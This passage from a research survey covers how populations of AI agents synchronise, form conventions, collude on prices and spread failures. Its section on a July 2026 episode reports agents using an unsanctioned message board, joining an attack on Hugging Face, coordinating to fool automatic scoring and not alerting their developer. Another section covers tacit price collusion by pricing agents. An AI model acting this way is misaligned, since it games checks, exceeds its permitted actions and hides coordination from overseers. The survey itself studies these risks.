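The researchers then told the agents that a request to the larger server had succeeded. Nine jobs remained, with one round to go. Seven requests to the larger server and two to the smaller one would have completed eight of them. With four of the five models, nearly all the agents chose the larger server, which could complete only six. The news still raised the number of jobs completed by GPT-6.1 Sol's groups from 2.1 to 6.0. Most Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents chose the smaller server, and their groups completed only 4.9 jobs.

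Telling agents how many competitors they had didn't reliably help. Haiku's agents all still chose the larger server. Luna's agents moved towards it when given the compact report and away from it when given the longer one.

Giving each agent a different number did help Sol and Gemini, as the previous section described, even though the number had no stated purpose. Sol's choices show why. In one test, its agents never chose the smaller server when their number was below 0.7, but chose it two thirds of the time when it was higher or equal. If nine agents have different numbers, a few of the numbers will usually be 0.7 or higher, so at least one agent will usually choose the smaller server. Agents that all have the same number tend to choose the same server. In 17 of 24 groups with a common number, all of Sol's agents chose the larger server. In the other seven, most agents chose the smaller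 one, and those groups completed only two to four jobs.

### When an ID number decides for everyone

Agents can also take their cue from numbers that nobody intended as a guide. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) studied groups of four agents that each decided separately whether to take part in an activity. The group's loss was

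(*f* − ⅓)²,

where *f* is the fraction that took part. Each agent's prompt also contained an ID, which was a very long random number. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved largely as if they divided the ID by its highest possible value and took part when the result was below one third.

With a separate random ID for each agent, this worked about as well as independent random choice, which has an expected loss of 0.056. When all four agents saw the same ID, about 90% of groups were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected by chance. If four agents always act together and take part a third of the time, their expected loss is

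⅓ × (1 − ⅓)² + ⅔ × (0 − ⅓)² ≈ 0.22.

The measured losses were 0.21 for Sol and 0.19 for Gemini, both worse than the loss of 0.11 if no agent had ever taken part. The average participation rate was still about right, so checking only the average would not have revealed the problem.

Giving agents different IDs doesn't always stop them from synchronising. Many systems put the creation time at the start of an ID, so IDs created at about the same time begin with the same digits. For IDs created in September 2026, those digits keep the whole number below 1% of its maximum. When agents received such IDs, 95% of Sol agents and 93% of Gemini agents took part, instead of a third.

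Telling agents to take part with a probability of one third, independently of each other, helped only partly. Groups with a shared ID were still unanimous 61% of the time with Sol and 69% with Gemini. Mixing models may not be enough either, because Sol and two Gemini models gave the same answer to the same ID in more than 90% of cases, though the researchers didn't test mixed groups. GPT-6 Luna relied less on the ID, and only a third of its groups were unanimous when they shared one. Giving each agent a private random number labelled as a random seed worked for all three models. In all 768 decisions, agents took part exactly when their number was below one third.

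### The same facts in a different format

The layout of the status report mattered in the server experiment. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested the effect of presentation in a more abstract setting in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*. They placed 17 agents around a circle. At each step, every agent read where the others were relative to itself and then moved forward, moved back or stayed. The agents were not told to line up. Some populations received six numbers that summarised the overall pattern, while others received the share of agents in each of 24 segments.

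GPT-5.4 mini agents lined up in all 12 runs when given the summary and in none when given the lists. Claude agents never lined up when given the summary. Given the lists, they lined up in every run when the steps were large. When the steps were smaller, they did so in two or five of six runs, depending on how the researchers labelled the segments.

The summary leaves out some detail, so this comparison changes the information as well as its format. To test format alone, the researchers held 48 situations fixed and gave GPT-5.4 mini the same six numbers either as text or as a table. They measured the change in its choices on a scale from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1 (no overlap). Switching formats produced an average change of 0.145, compared with 0.07 when they repeated the same prompt, though more than half the situations showed no change. Adding irrelevant text had a larger effect,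 at 0.41.

They didn't test whether a table alone could change how an interacting population behaves, and the agents had no goal that synchronising could help or hurt. The server experiment is better evidence that layout can affect useful work. This sensitivity to wording also makes simulations with such agents harder to trust.

### What a platform can safely broadcast

An explanation of how the system works is probably the safest message to send to everyone. The 69-word explanation reduced missed deadlines in all three models tested for this effect (Luna, Haiku and Gemini), and it would not need updating every minute. But an explanation can still cause crowding. With the longer report, Haiku's agents left the smaller server unused in 11 of 12 groups once they learned that the larger one might recover.

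Current figures on remaining capacity can also help, as they did in the freight market. If the figures are likely to be out of date by the time agents act, the platform should use them to steer only a small part of the traffic. A forecast of what other agents will do is riskier, because agents' responses to it can make it wrong.

Staggering updates may also reduce crowding. Mitzenmacher found that queues were much shorter when jobs saw reports of varied ages than when every report was equally old, even though the average age was the same. This works partly because some jobs get very recent information. Staggered updates would therefore give some customers an advantage, so a platform that uses them should rotate the order to keep the same customers from always coming last.

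The platform could also recommend different options to different agents. In the last round of the server experiment, it could send seven agents to the larger server and two to the smaller one. An agent at the larger server would have a 6/7 chance of success, which would fall to 2/3 if it moved. An agent at the smaller server would be certain to succeed, but its chance would fall to 3/4 if it moved. No agent would gain by ignoring its recommendation if the others followed theirs, so this could work even for agents with competing principals. Ordinary software should assign the two guaranteed places using fresh random numbers rather than customer IDs.

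No broadcast is safe for every model. If a platform sends the simple road tip, travel times could rise from 64 to 92 minutes when its users' agents switch from GPT-5.4 mini to GPT-6 Luna, even if the platform's own software stays the same. The platform should therefore test each message on whole groups of agents running the same models as its users' agents, and repeat the tests when those models change.

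## How agents settle on conventions and organise without a plan

Agents that share scarce capacity need to make different choices, but some tasks succeed only if all agents make the same choice. For example, two booking agents must both read "3/4" as 3 April or both read it as 4 March. Their shared reading is a convention, a pattern that members of a group follow because the others do, although a different pattern would have worked as well.

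### The naming game

The naming game is a simple model of how conventions form. In the classical version, every agent keeps a list of words for some object, and all the lists start empty. At each step, one randomly chosen agent says a word from its list to another, inventing one if it has none. If the listener doesn't know the word, it adds it to its list. If the listener does know it, both agents delete all their other words. Suppose the speaker has "blip" and "tark", and the listener has "blip" and "zorp". If the speaker says "blip", both keep only "blip". Because each match removes competing words from both lists, all the agents eventually share one word, although nobody chose it for the group.

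According to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), the number of encounters agents need to reach consensus grows with the number of agents to the power of 1.5. A group 100 times as large therefore needs 1,000 times as many encounters, or ten times as many per agent.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether groups of language models settle on a shared convention. Each group had 24 copies of one model. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five encounters. The instructions described a game with a single partner and never mentioned a group, but groups still settled on one letter with each of the four models tested.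 Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed on a letter, after about as many encounters per agent as smaller groups.

Agents can also make the same choice without forming a convention. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), agents running on five of the models matched in all of the first twenty encounters because they always picked the first name on the list, a habit they shared before they met. Ashery and colleagues ruled out this effect by shuffling the letters for each agent at every encounter.

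### A preference that no single agent has

When the only letters were Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 70B had no clear preference at first, choosing M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials. But their groups tended to settle on M because of how agents reacted to their past encounters. After one encounter, agents nearly always kept a letter that had matched their partner's and dropped one that hadn't. After two mismatches, agents that had played M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. By the third encounter, agents chose M about 56% of the time, and each M made later matches on M more likely.

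A test of agents without any history would miss this preference. Ashery and colleagues found the asymmetry by giving a single agent invented histories, so a test of that kind would reveal at least the start of the preference.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended this method to much larger groups. They measured how likely four models were to choose each of two words for every possible memory of five encounters, then used those probabilities to simulate groups without running the models. Interaction could strengthen or reverse an individual preference, or create a new one. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Individual agents had nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his" whichever model they used, but groups using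 Qwen or Phi settled on "her", while those using GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his".

Larger groups were also more predictable. If each agent has a 55% chance of starting with a particular one of two words, that word will have the initial majority in about 63% of groups of 11 agents, but 99.9% of groups of 1,001. Flint and colleagues found that above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. This size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A convention among thousands of copies of one model may therefore look like a historical accident even though the same one would emerge every time.

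Each of these groups used a single model, so the thresholds may not apply to mixed populations. In a university article from City St George's, Flint suggests that collusion and cooperation could also depend on group size, and that current tests may miss this because they don't vary the number of agents. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) varied group size from 20 to 500 agents for three models that chose between opposing opinions. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed about the same or became slightly stronger.

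### Overturning a convention

Ashery and colleagues tested how stable conventions are by introducing agents that always used the other letter into groups that had already agreed on one. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B (a single agent in a group of 48) to 67% with the older Llama 2. In a comparable laboratory experiment with people, the threshold was 25%.

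The persistent agents have an advantage because they never change their choice, so a mismatch can convert only the other side. A letter is also easier to replace if the model's groups would be less likely to choose it. Groups using Llama 3.1 abandoned their less likely letter even without persistent agents. Thresholds also vary among other models. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, two models changed convention at 20%, five needed 30% or more, and two never changed at any share tested.

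Where new identities are easy to create, one owner could form such a minority. Adding 334 agents to a population of 1,000 would make them 25% of the new total.

### When sellers charge the same price

Suppose the pricing agents of several rival hotels all charge $150 a night and have never exchanged a message. They may have calculated the same price separately, perhaps because they run on the same model. They may be imitating each other, copying what others do whether or not matching brings any benefit. Or they may be colluding to keep prices above the competitive level. Collusion is explicit if the sellers exchange promises, and tacit if each keeps its price high only because it expects the others to punish a cut.

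Tacit collusion resembles a convention, since many different prices could be stable. But nobody in the naming game gains by using a different word, while a colluding hotel could gain today by undercutting the others. Suppose two hotels each earn $500 a day at the high price and $200 at the competitive one. A hotel that undercuts earns $900 for one day, after which a permanent price war leaves it with $200 a day. If *δ* is the discount factor for one day, keeping the price high pays when

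500/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 900 + 200*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which means when *δ* is at least 4/7, or about 0.57. Two sufficiently patient agents can therefore keep prices high without talking. The invented tests below would help to tell the explanations apart.

| Explanation | If the agents can no longer see each other's prices | If the experimenter makes one agent charge $130 for a day |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calculation | Prices stay at $150 | The others stay at $150 |
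| Imitation | Prices drift apart | The others copy the cut, and it may last |
| Tacit collusion | Prices fall, because nobody can detect a cut | The others cut prices for a while, then all return to $150 |

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes a similar procedure for recognising norms in any group of agents. The researcher first checks that behaviour has become more uniform, then removes the agents' means of rewarding or punishing each other to see whether the uniformity disappears. Finally, the researcher runs the system many times. If it always ends in the same place, the situation, rather than a norm, dictates the outcome. For example, competition among high-speed trading firms cut the round trip for data between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13 and then to 8.5, but it could only lead towards the highest possible speed.

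Anagnou and Salge cite a 2020 simulation in which simple learning algorithms kept prices above the competitive level and punished price cuts with temporary price wars. The prices they settled on varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings. Both the price wars and this variation are consistent with tacit collusion.

The evidence for language models is less complete. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which agents charged high prices without any instruction to collude. The agents tended to follow their rivals' previous prices, which could be either collusion or imitation. Inserting worries about a price war into an agent's reasoning made it charge more, which is a better clue that the agents were colluding. Small changes in the instructions also had a large effect on prices.

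Differences between sellers make tacit collusion harder. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of identical patient agents kept prices high, but prices fell when the agents differed. Rivals that all use the same model may therefore find it easier to keep prices up. An instruction to avoid collusion could bring prices down to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to the cost of the product. This is lower than self-interested sellers would charge even if they ignored the future, so the instruction probably did more than remove the fear of retaliation. The instruction is easy to add, but as Baronchelli notes, firms can profit from high prices that nobody agreed on, so they have little reason to use it.

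### A town where wages and prices barely moved

Agents can also get stuck because none of them makes the first change. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses and could set their prices and wages. The researchers compared two-week runs with few tourists and with many, using eight or nine runs for each.

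| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist arrivals per hour | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales, out of 762 | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items whose price changed | 0.27% | 0.32% | No clear difference |

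In an ordinary boom, a busy restaurant might raise its prices or offer higher wages to attract staff, and other employers would have to respond. This didn't happen in the town, where agents changed a price only about 18 times in the roughly 28,000 actions of each run. About 96% of their economic actions succeeded, so general incompetence doesn't explain this. The agents also spent very little unexpected money. When 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each, they still held about 97% of it 13 days later, whereas people typically spend between 20% and 50% of a windfall.

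The study's design probably contributed to the result. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that their menu prices were sticky from the start, and they didn't test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would help. In addition, 97% of invitations to talk failed because of a limit on simultaneous conversations, so workers had little chance to compare wages or bargain together. In the freight market described earlier, prices rose quickly because a fixed rule raised them whenever demand exceeded capacity.

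All the runs in the table used the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. In other runs of the town, replacing it with gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome the researchers measured, and median wealth fell by 23%. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect, though the researchers tested this with only six pairs of runs. The experiment shows that agents can carry out individual transactions well while the economy fails to adjust, but it doesn't show that markets run by agents will usually be this rigid.

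### The swarm of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, and each was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. The main aim of their work together was to find a general way to fool the automatic scoring, which would have helped all of them.

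The agents developed a hierarchy within days. The agent that started the board passed its work to a newer one with a larger budget, which began giving out assignments. Other agents split these up and passed parts on. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also used common signals to show who was responsible for something, or to pause or forbid an action. These conventions didn't always work, and some cooperation broke down into conflict.

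Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were active when the attack began, and had been on the board for at least four hours by then, soon joined it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

In an August essay, Baronchelli described the episode as coordination rather than an awakening. A shared board could let every agent use what one had discovered, so no commander needed to understand the whole operation. METR's figures support this, since even the main coordinator sent only about 10% of all assignments during its active periods.

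The organisation may have been less spontaneous than it looks. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, mentions OpenAI's disclosure that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so some of the habits seen in July may have formed earlier. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, adds that developers had reportedly tuned the model towards cooperation, which would make the communication less surprising. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they may have missed some of what happened.

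### From one owner to many

The July agents belonged to one owner, and Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to a model other than the main one. The episode therefore shows that a large population can organise itself when its members have compatible goals. Agents that work for competitors would have less reason to make sacrifices for each other. If an experiment ruins one agent's task but raises the chance of success for 300 others by one percentage point each, the population gains three successful tasks on average and loses one. But if every task belongs to a different customer, one customer loses a task for the benefit of the others, and running the experiment would serve that customer only with some form of compensation. The agents would also need a reason to believe what a rival's agent posted on the board.

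Agents with different owners can still share an interest that conflicts with someone else's. Sellers' agents all benefit from higher prices, and providers' agents might all benefit from learning how a router scores them. The July episode is probably most relevant to these cases.

Cooperation that requires restraint is harder to maintain. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch. If nobody penalises the ten, more boats will ignore the next warning. Agents from careful developers could lose business to agents from less careful developers in the same way, even if most of the population starts out well behaved.

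### A public network of agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is closer to an ecosystem than the July swarm because its agents have many owners. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents over eight months. As on human sites, a few posts and communities attracted most of the activity, and interest in a typical post faded quickly. On Reddit, upvotes rise roughly in proportion to comments, but a Moltbook post with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes.

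These similarities don't show that the agents developed human-like social rules. Moltbook copies Reddit's design, and its feed can rank posts by votes, which could produce some of the same concentration. The number of independent participants is also unclear. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered agents, or about 88 agents each. The site had no way to check whether an agent was acting on its own. One early craze was a mock religion called "Crustafarianism", but *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that public records can't show how much of such activity came from the agents and how much from people prompting them.

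## How local faults become collective failures

A small, local fault, such as one bad update or one server that stops responding, can affect a whole population of agents in three ways.

| Mechanism | Example | What helps | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause: many systems share a model or supplier | A model update misreads dates, and every agent that runs on it books the wrong nights | Systems that fail on different cases | More copies of the same model |
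| Propagation: one failure overloads or misleads the next system | A booking site goes down, and its users overload a second one | Spare capacity and limits on retries | A second site that is already nearly full |
| Synchronised reaction: all systems respond to the same event | After a storm warning, every agent cancels at once and the hotels' systems crash | Staggered actions and limits on total volume | A more accurate storm warning |

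A shared router that leaves all its users on a worse model is a common cause of failure, but systems can also have a common cause of failure without sharing a supplier. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that several models can fail together because their developers trained them on similar data. Customers can find these shared errors only by testing, whereas they can find a shared supplier by reading contracts.

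### Models that make the same mistakes

Suppose three AI reviewers check the same contracts, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. If their errors are identical, the majority is wrong 10% of the time and two of the reviewers are useless.

Language models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one multiple-choice leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers, which makes them less useful as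 checks on each other.

Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on what the researcher counts as independence, and on which models and questions the study includes. Human forecasters are one possible benchmark. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors.

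If *ρ* is the average correlation between reviewers' errors, *k* reviewers are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Guneet Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another. With a *ρ* of 0.39, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more like them could never bring the total above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The true shortfall may be smaller, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and on many items the people disagreed.

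The average correlation between reviewers' errors doesn't show how often they all fail together. Suppose three reviewers each get 100 of 1,000 contracts wrong, and each pair has 30 errors in common, which gives a correlation of 0.22. If every pair shares the same 30 errors, the majority is wrong on 30 contracts, and all three reviewers are wrong on each of them. If each pair shares a different 30, the majority is wrong on 90 contracts, but no contract is misjudged by all three.

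In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested, from 21 developers, failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems. That is 5.2%, more than twice the rate expected from the models' pairwise correlations. Voting or routing can't help with these problems, because no model got them right.

Some systems are independent of each other, but a buyer has to test for this on the task in question. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), a group of leading models had correlations of about 0.90 with each other, while Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12. But in the forecasting study, Claude's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.74.

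Majority voting can also be less accurate than using the best single model. On questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

### How a more accurate algorithm can leave everyone worse off

A shared algorithm can do harm even if it is more accurate than the alternatives. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list.

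This example uses one of the paper's models of ranking errors. Three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 points to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of the firm's hire.

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 62.1 | 61.4 |
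| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm is better off using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both use it, they average 61.8 points, less than the 62.1 they would average if both used their own rankings. The firm that hires first gains 2.2 points from the algorithm's accuracy. The other firm loses 2.7 points because it has to take the second name on the same list, while a separate ranking would give it a fresh chance to spot the best remaining candidate.

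The theorem has two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking. Many standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions, but in one common model, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

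The loss is often small. It is about 0.5% in the example above and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's, and it disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms choosing for themselves get at least half of the best possible total value. This guarantee is weak, but it holds for any number of firms, as long as each ranking is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order.

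The same algorithm could reject a job applicant everywhere. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had picked interviewees at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared errors may not explain all of the difference.

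Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the number of people left without a job depends on the number of jobs, so a shared algorithm mainly changes which people are left out. They take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm loses information that several would provide. Firms could combine several algorithms into one, but it is unclear how practical this is, and the gain would be small if the algorithms make the same mistakes.

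### When one failure overloads the rest

If *N* equal providers share traffic evenly and one fails, the others can absorb its traffic only if each was using at most

(*N* − 1)/*N*

of its capacity. For three providers, the limit is 67%. If they run at 70%, a failure leaves two providers at 105%, and the fault in one becomes a fault in all three. Ten providers could each run at 90%.

Market concentration makes this protection more expensive. If all providers are equally busy and one with a fraction *s* of total capacity fails, the others can absorb its load only if they were running at 1 − *s* of their capacity or less. If the failed provider had 60% of total capacity, that limit is 40%. Spare chips earn nothing and mostly protect a rival's customers, so providers will probably keep too few unless someone pays them to keep more or a regulator requires it.

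Traffic must also go where there is spare capacity. If three providers each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, dividing its traffic equally puts the other two at 90% each. If every router has the same provider next on its backup list, that provider goes to 120% while the third stays at 60%.

#### How retries prolong an overload

Suppose a host can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. If a request fails, the agent that sent it tries again up to three times. A brief fault creates a wave of retries that overloads the host. It then wastes half its effort on requests whose senders have stopped waiting, so only 500 a second succeed. If a fraction *f* of attempts fail, the host receives

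800(1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³)

attempts a second. This settles at about 2,300, with *f* at 0.78. Every second, 500 agents get an answer and 300 give up after four attempts. The original fault is gone and the host has enough capacity for everyone, but the overload continues.

If the retry rule stayed the same, new requests would have to fall from 800 to about 530 a second for the host to recover. The host would also recover if retries stopped, which would cut the load to 800, or if they were limited to a tenth of new requests, for a total of 880. The limit has to cover the whole chain of systems. If an agent, a router and a host's internal software each make up to four attempts, one request can turn into 4³, or 64, attempts.

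Engineers also use software "circuit breakers", which stop sending requests to a failing service for a while and then test it with a few. This protects the failing service, but if the traffic goes to a backup, the backup needs spare capacity.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer find a widely used Amazon database service in Northern Virginia. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, traced the failure to a timing fault in automation designed to make the service more resilient. The fault left the service's address record empty, and the automation couldn't repair the record.

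Resiliency Architect explains how this happened. An automatic process that was running late replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another process, which was clearing out old sets, then deleted this one, even though it was now in use.

Engineers restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but customers had problems for almost twelve more hours. While the database was down, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost track of many of them. According to *AWS DynamoDB US-East-1 Outage Explained* (2025), this system then collapsed under its backlog and recovered three hours after the database did.

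Automatic failover caused further trouble when Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, began removing capacity that failed health checks and then restoring it. *Technical Autopsy of the AWS US EAST 1 Internal DNS Resolution Failure* reports that engineers turned the failover off at 9:36 a.m. to stop these swings.

Amazon switched off the faulty address automation worldwide until it could fix the timing problem. InfoQ (2025) reports that it also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, and to slow incoming work when queues grow. These limits should make the next fault less likely to spread, though they would not have prevented the original one.

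Amazon could make these changes because it owned all the systems involved. In an ecosystem, one company's failover may overload another company's service, and nobody has the authority to switch off both.

### When every trader gets the same news

Agents can also cause a collective failure even when every system is working as designed. Most of the evidence comes from simulated financial markets, where researchers can compare prices with a known true value.

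Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the true value, and then compared what was left. If these remainders have variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *ρ*, their average over *N* traders has variance

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

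Adding more traders reduces only the first term. The second remains however many there are, and Ross and colleagues estimate it at about half of a single model's variance. Correlations were higher between more capable models, and having the same developer made no significant difference. The evidence about capability is weak, though, because the 21 pairs compared came from only seven models.

The researchers then simulated a market for one asset, in which AI traders gradually replaced traders that bought and sold at random. The AI traders in each market were all copies of one model. The more AI traders there were, the more closely the price followed the asset's true value, because the traders reasoned similarly and their reasoning was correct.

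In another version, every AI trader saw eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The same comments misled all three models tested, so mixing models might not have helped much.

The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured whether they would follow a false instruction. Each condition had only three runs. The market simulations compared too few models to show that better models make markets riskier, which is what the paper's title suggests.

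### Crowding and forced selling

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Saurabh Kohli (2026) distinguishes two kinds of risk from AI agents that manage people's savings. In crowding, agents with similar opinions buy the same shares and sell others. This distorts the prices of individual shares but mostly moves money within the market. In forced selling, automatic rules make agents move money out of shares, for example when prices become more volatile or a client has lost 15%.

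Forced selling can trigger more of itself. If each 1% fall causes sales that lower prices by another *κ*%, an initial fall of *d* grows to

*d* / (1 − *κ*).

With *κ* at 0.5, a 2% fall becomes a 4% fall. In the main simulation, *κ* is much smaller because each additional sale moves the price less than the one before.

That simulation covers 20 large US companies. One AI provider serves 80.5% of the agents, which matches the leading chatbot's share of worldwide usage in September 2026. When agents manage 5% of the market, their trades lower the overall index by at least 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The table shows how several changes affect this figure.

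| Change | Effect on the size of the fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | No clear effect (+0.2%) |
| Large trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A daily cap on agents' trading once it passes a set level | −35% |
| Different risk rules for different clients | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

Having more providers helped when only one of them received false information. The index fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents, 0.67% when it served 40% and 0.19% when it served 10%. When every provider received the false information, the index fell by 1.2% to 1.3%, whether there was one dominant provider or ten equal ones.

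The finding that model diversity doesn't reduce forced selling is partly built into the simulation, because each client's risk rule stays the same whichever AI provider the client uses. If real agents use their own judgement about when to sell, a mix of models could help more. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) does find a benefit from diversity in a theoretical model, where algorithmic investors stabilise international capital flows when their models differ and amplify the swings when their models converge.

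*Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) points out that two funds with different models can still buy and sell the same assets at the same time if they read similar data and have similar goals.

Kohli also replayed real crashes with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents made the 2020 fall 8.6 percentage points deeper. In 2008 and 2022 they sold early and bought back before the bottom, so they did not deepen those falls. Ordinary volatility barely changed even when agents managed 15% of the market, so a regulator that watched only volatility would miss the danger. The simulation does not include investors who deliberately trade against the agents, and such investors could make the falls smaller or larger.

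### The Bank of England's concern

In the June speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents could "amplify volatility in stress" if they respond similarly to the same triggers. Breeden asked whether markets need safeguards such as circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. A news report by Constantin (2026) had a stronger headline, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*.

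The danger is still mostly hypothetical. Breeden acknowledged that trading firms mainly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. The Bank is running simulations with other central banks to find out which features could make agents herd. Ross and colleagues' results also suggest that similar agents can make markets more accurate when their information is good.

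Market circuit breakers act late. The one in Kohli's simulation, modelled on the US rule, takes effect only after the index has fallen 7% in a day. A cap on agents' total trading can act earlier, but when used alone it took effect on about 15% of days and would often have interrupted ordinary business. When agents also spread out their trades and had different risk rules, the cap took effect on only 0.7% of days.

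Someone also has to know how much the agents are trading in total, which no single firm can see. Saurabh Kohli proposes that platforms combine their figures in encrypted form, so that a regulator learns the market-wide total without seeing any client's trades.

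## Simulation methods and the questions each can answer

Most of the evidence about crowding, collusion and crashes among AI agents comes from simulations, because nobody can restart a real market or crash one on purpose. The simulations range from a single equation to systems that call a language model for every decision, which take the most computation. The table matches common questions to the methods that suit them.

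| Question | Method | What it represents | What it leaves out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could early luck decide which provider wins? | Urn model | How often agents have chosen each provider | Why they chose it | Seconds on a laptop |
| Whose share grows in the long run? | Replicator equation | Shares and average success | Chance and individual differences | Almost none |
| What does a very large population do on average? | Mean-field model | A typical agent reacting to the average | Who interacts with whom | Almost none |
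| When does a host become overloaded? | Queueing or discrete-event model | Arrivals, waiting times, failures and retries | Why agents chose that host | Seconds to hours |
| How far does a fault or a false message spread? | Network model | Who is connected to whom | How agents interpret the message | Seconds to hours |
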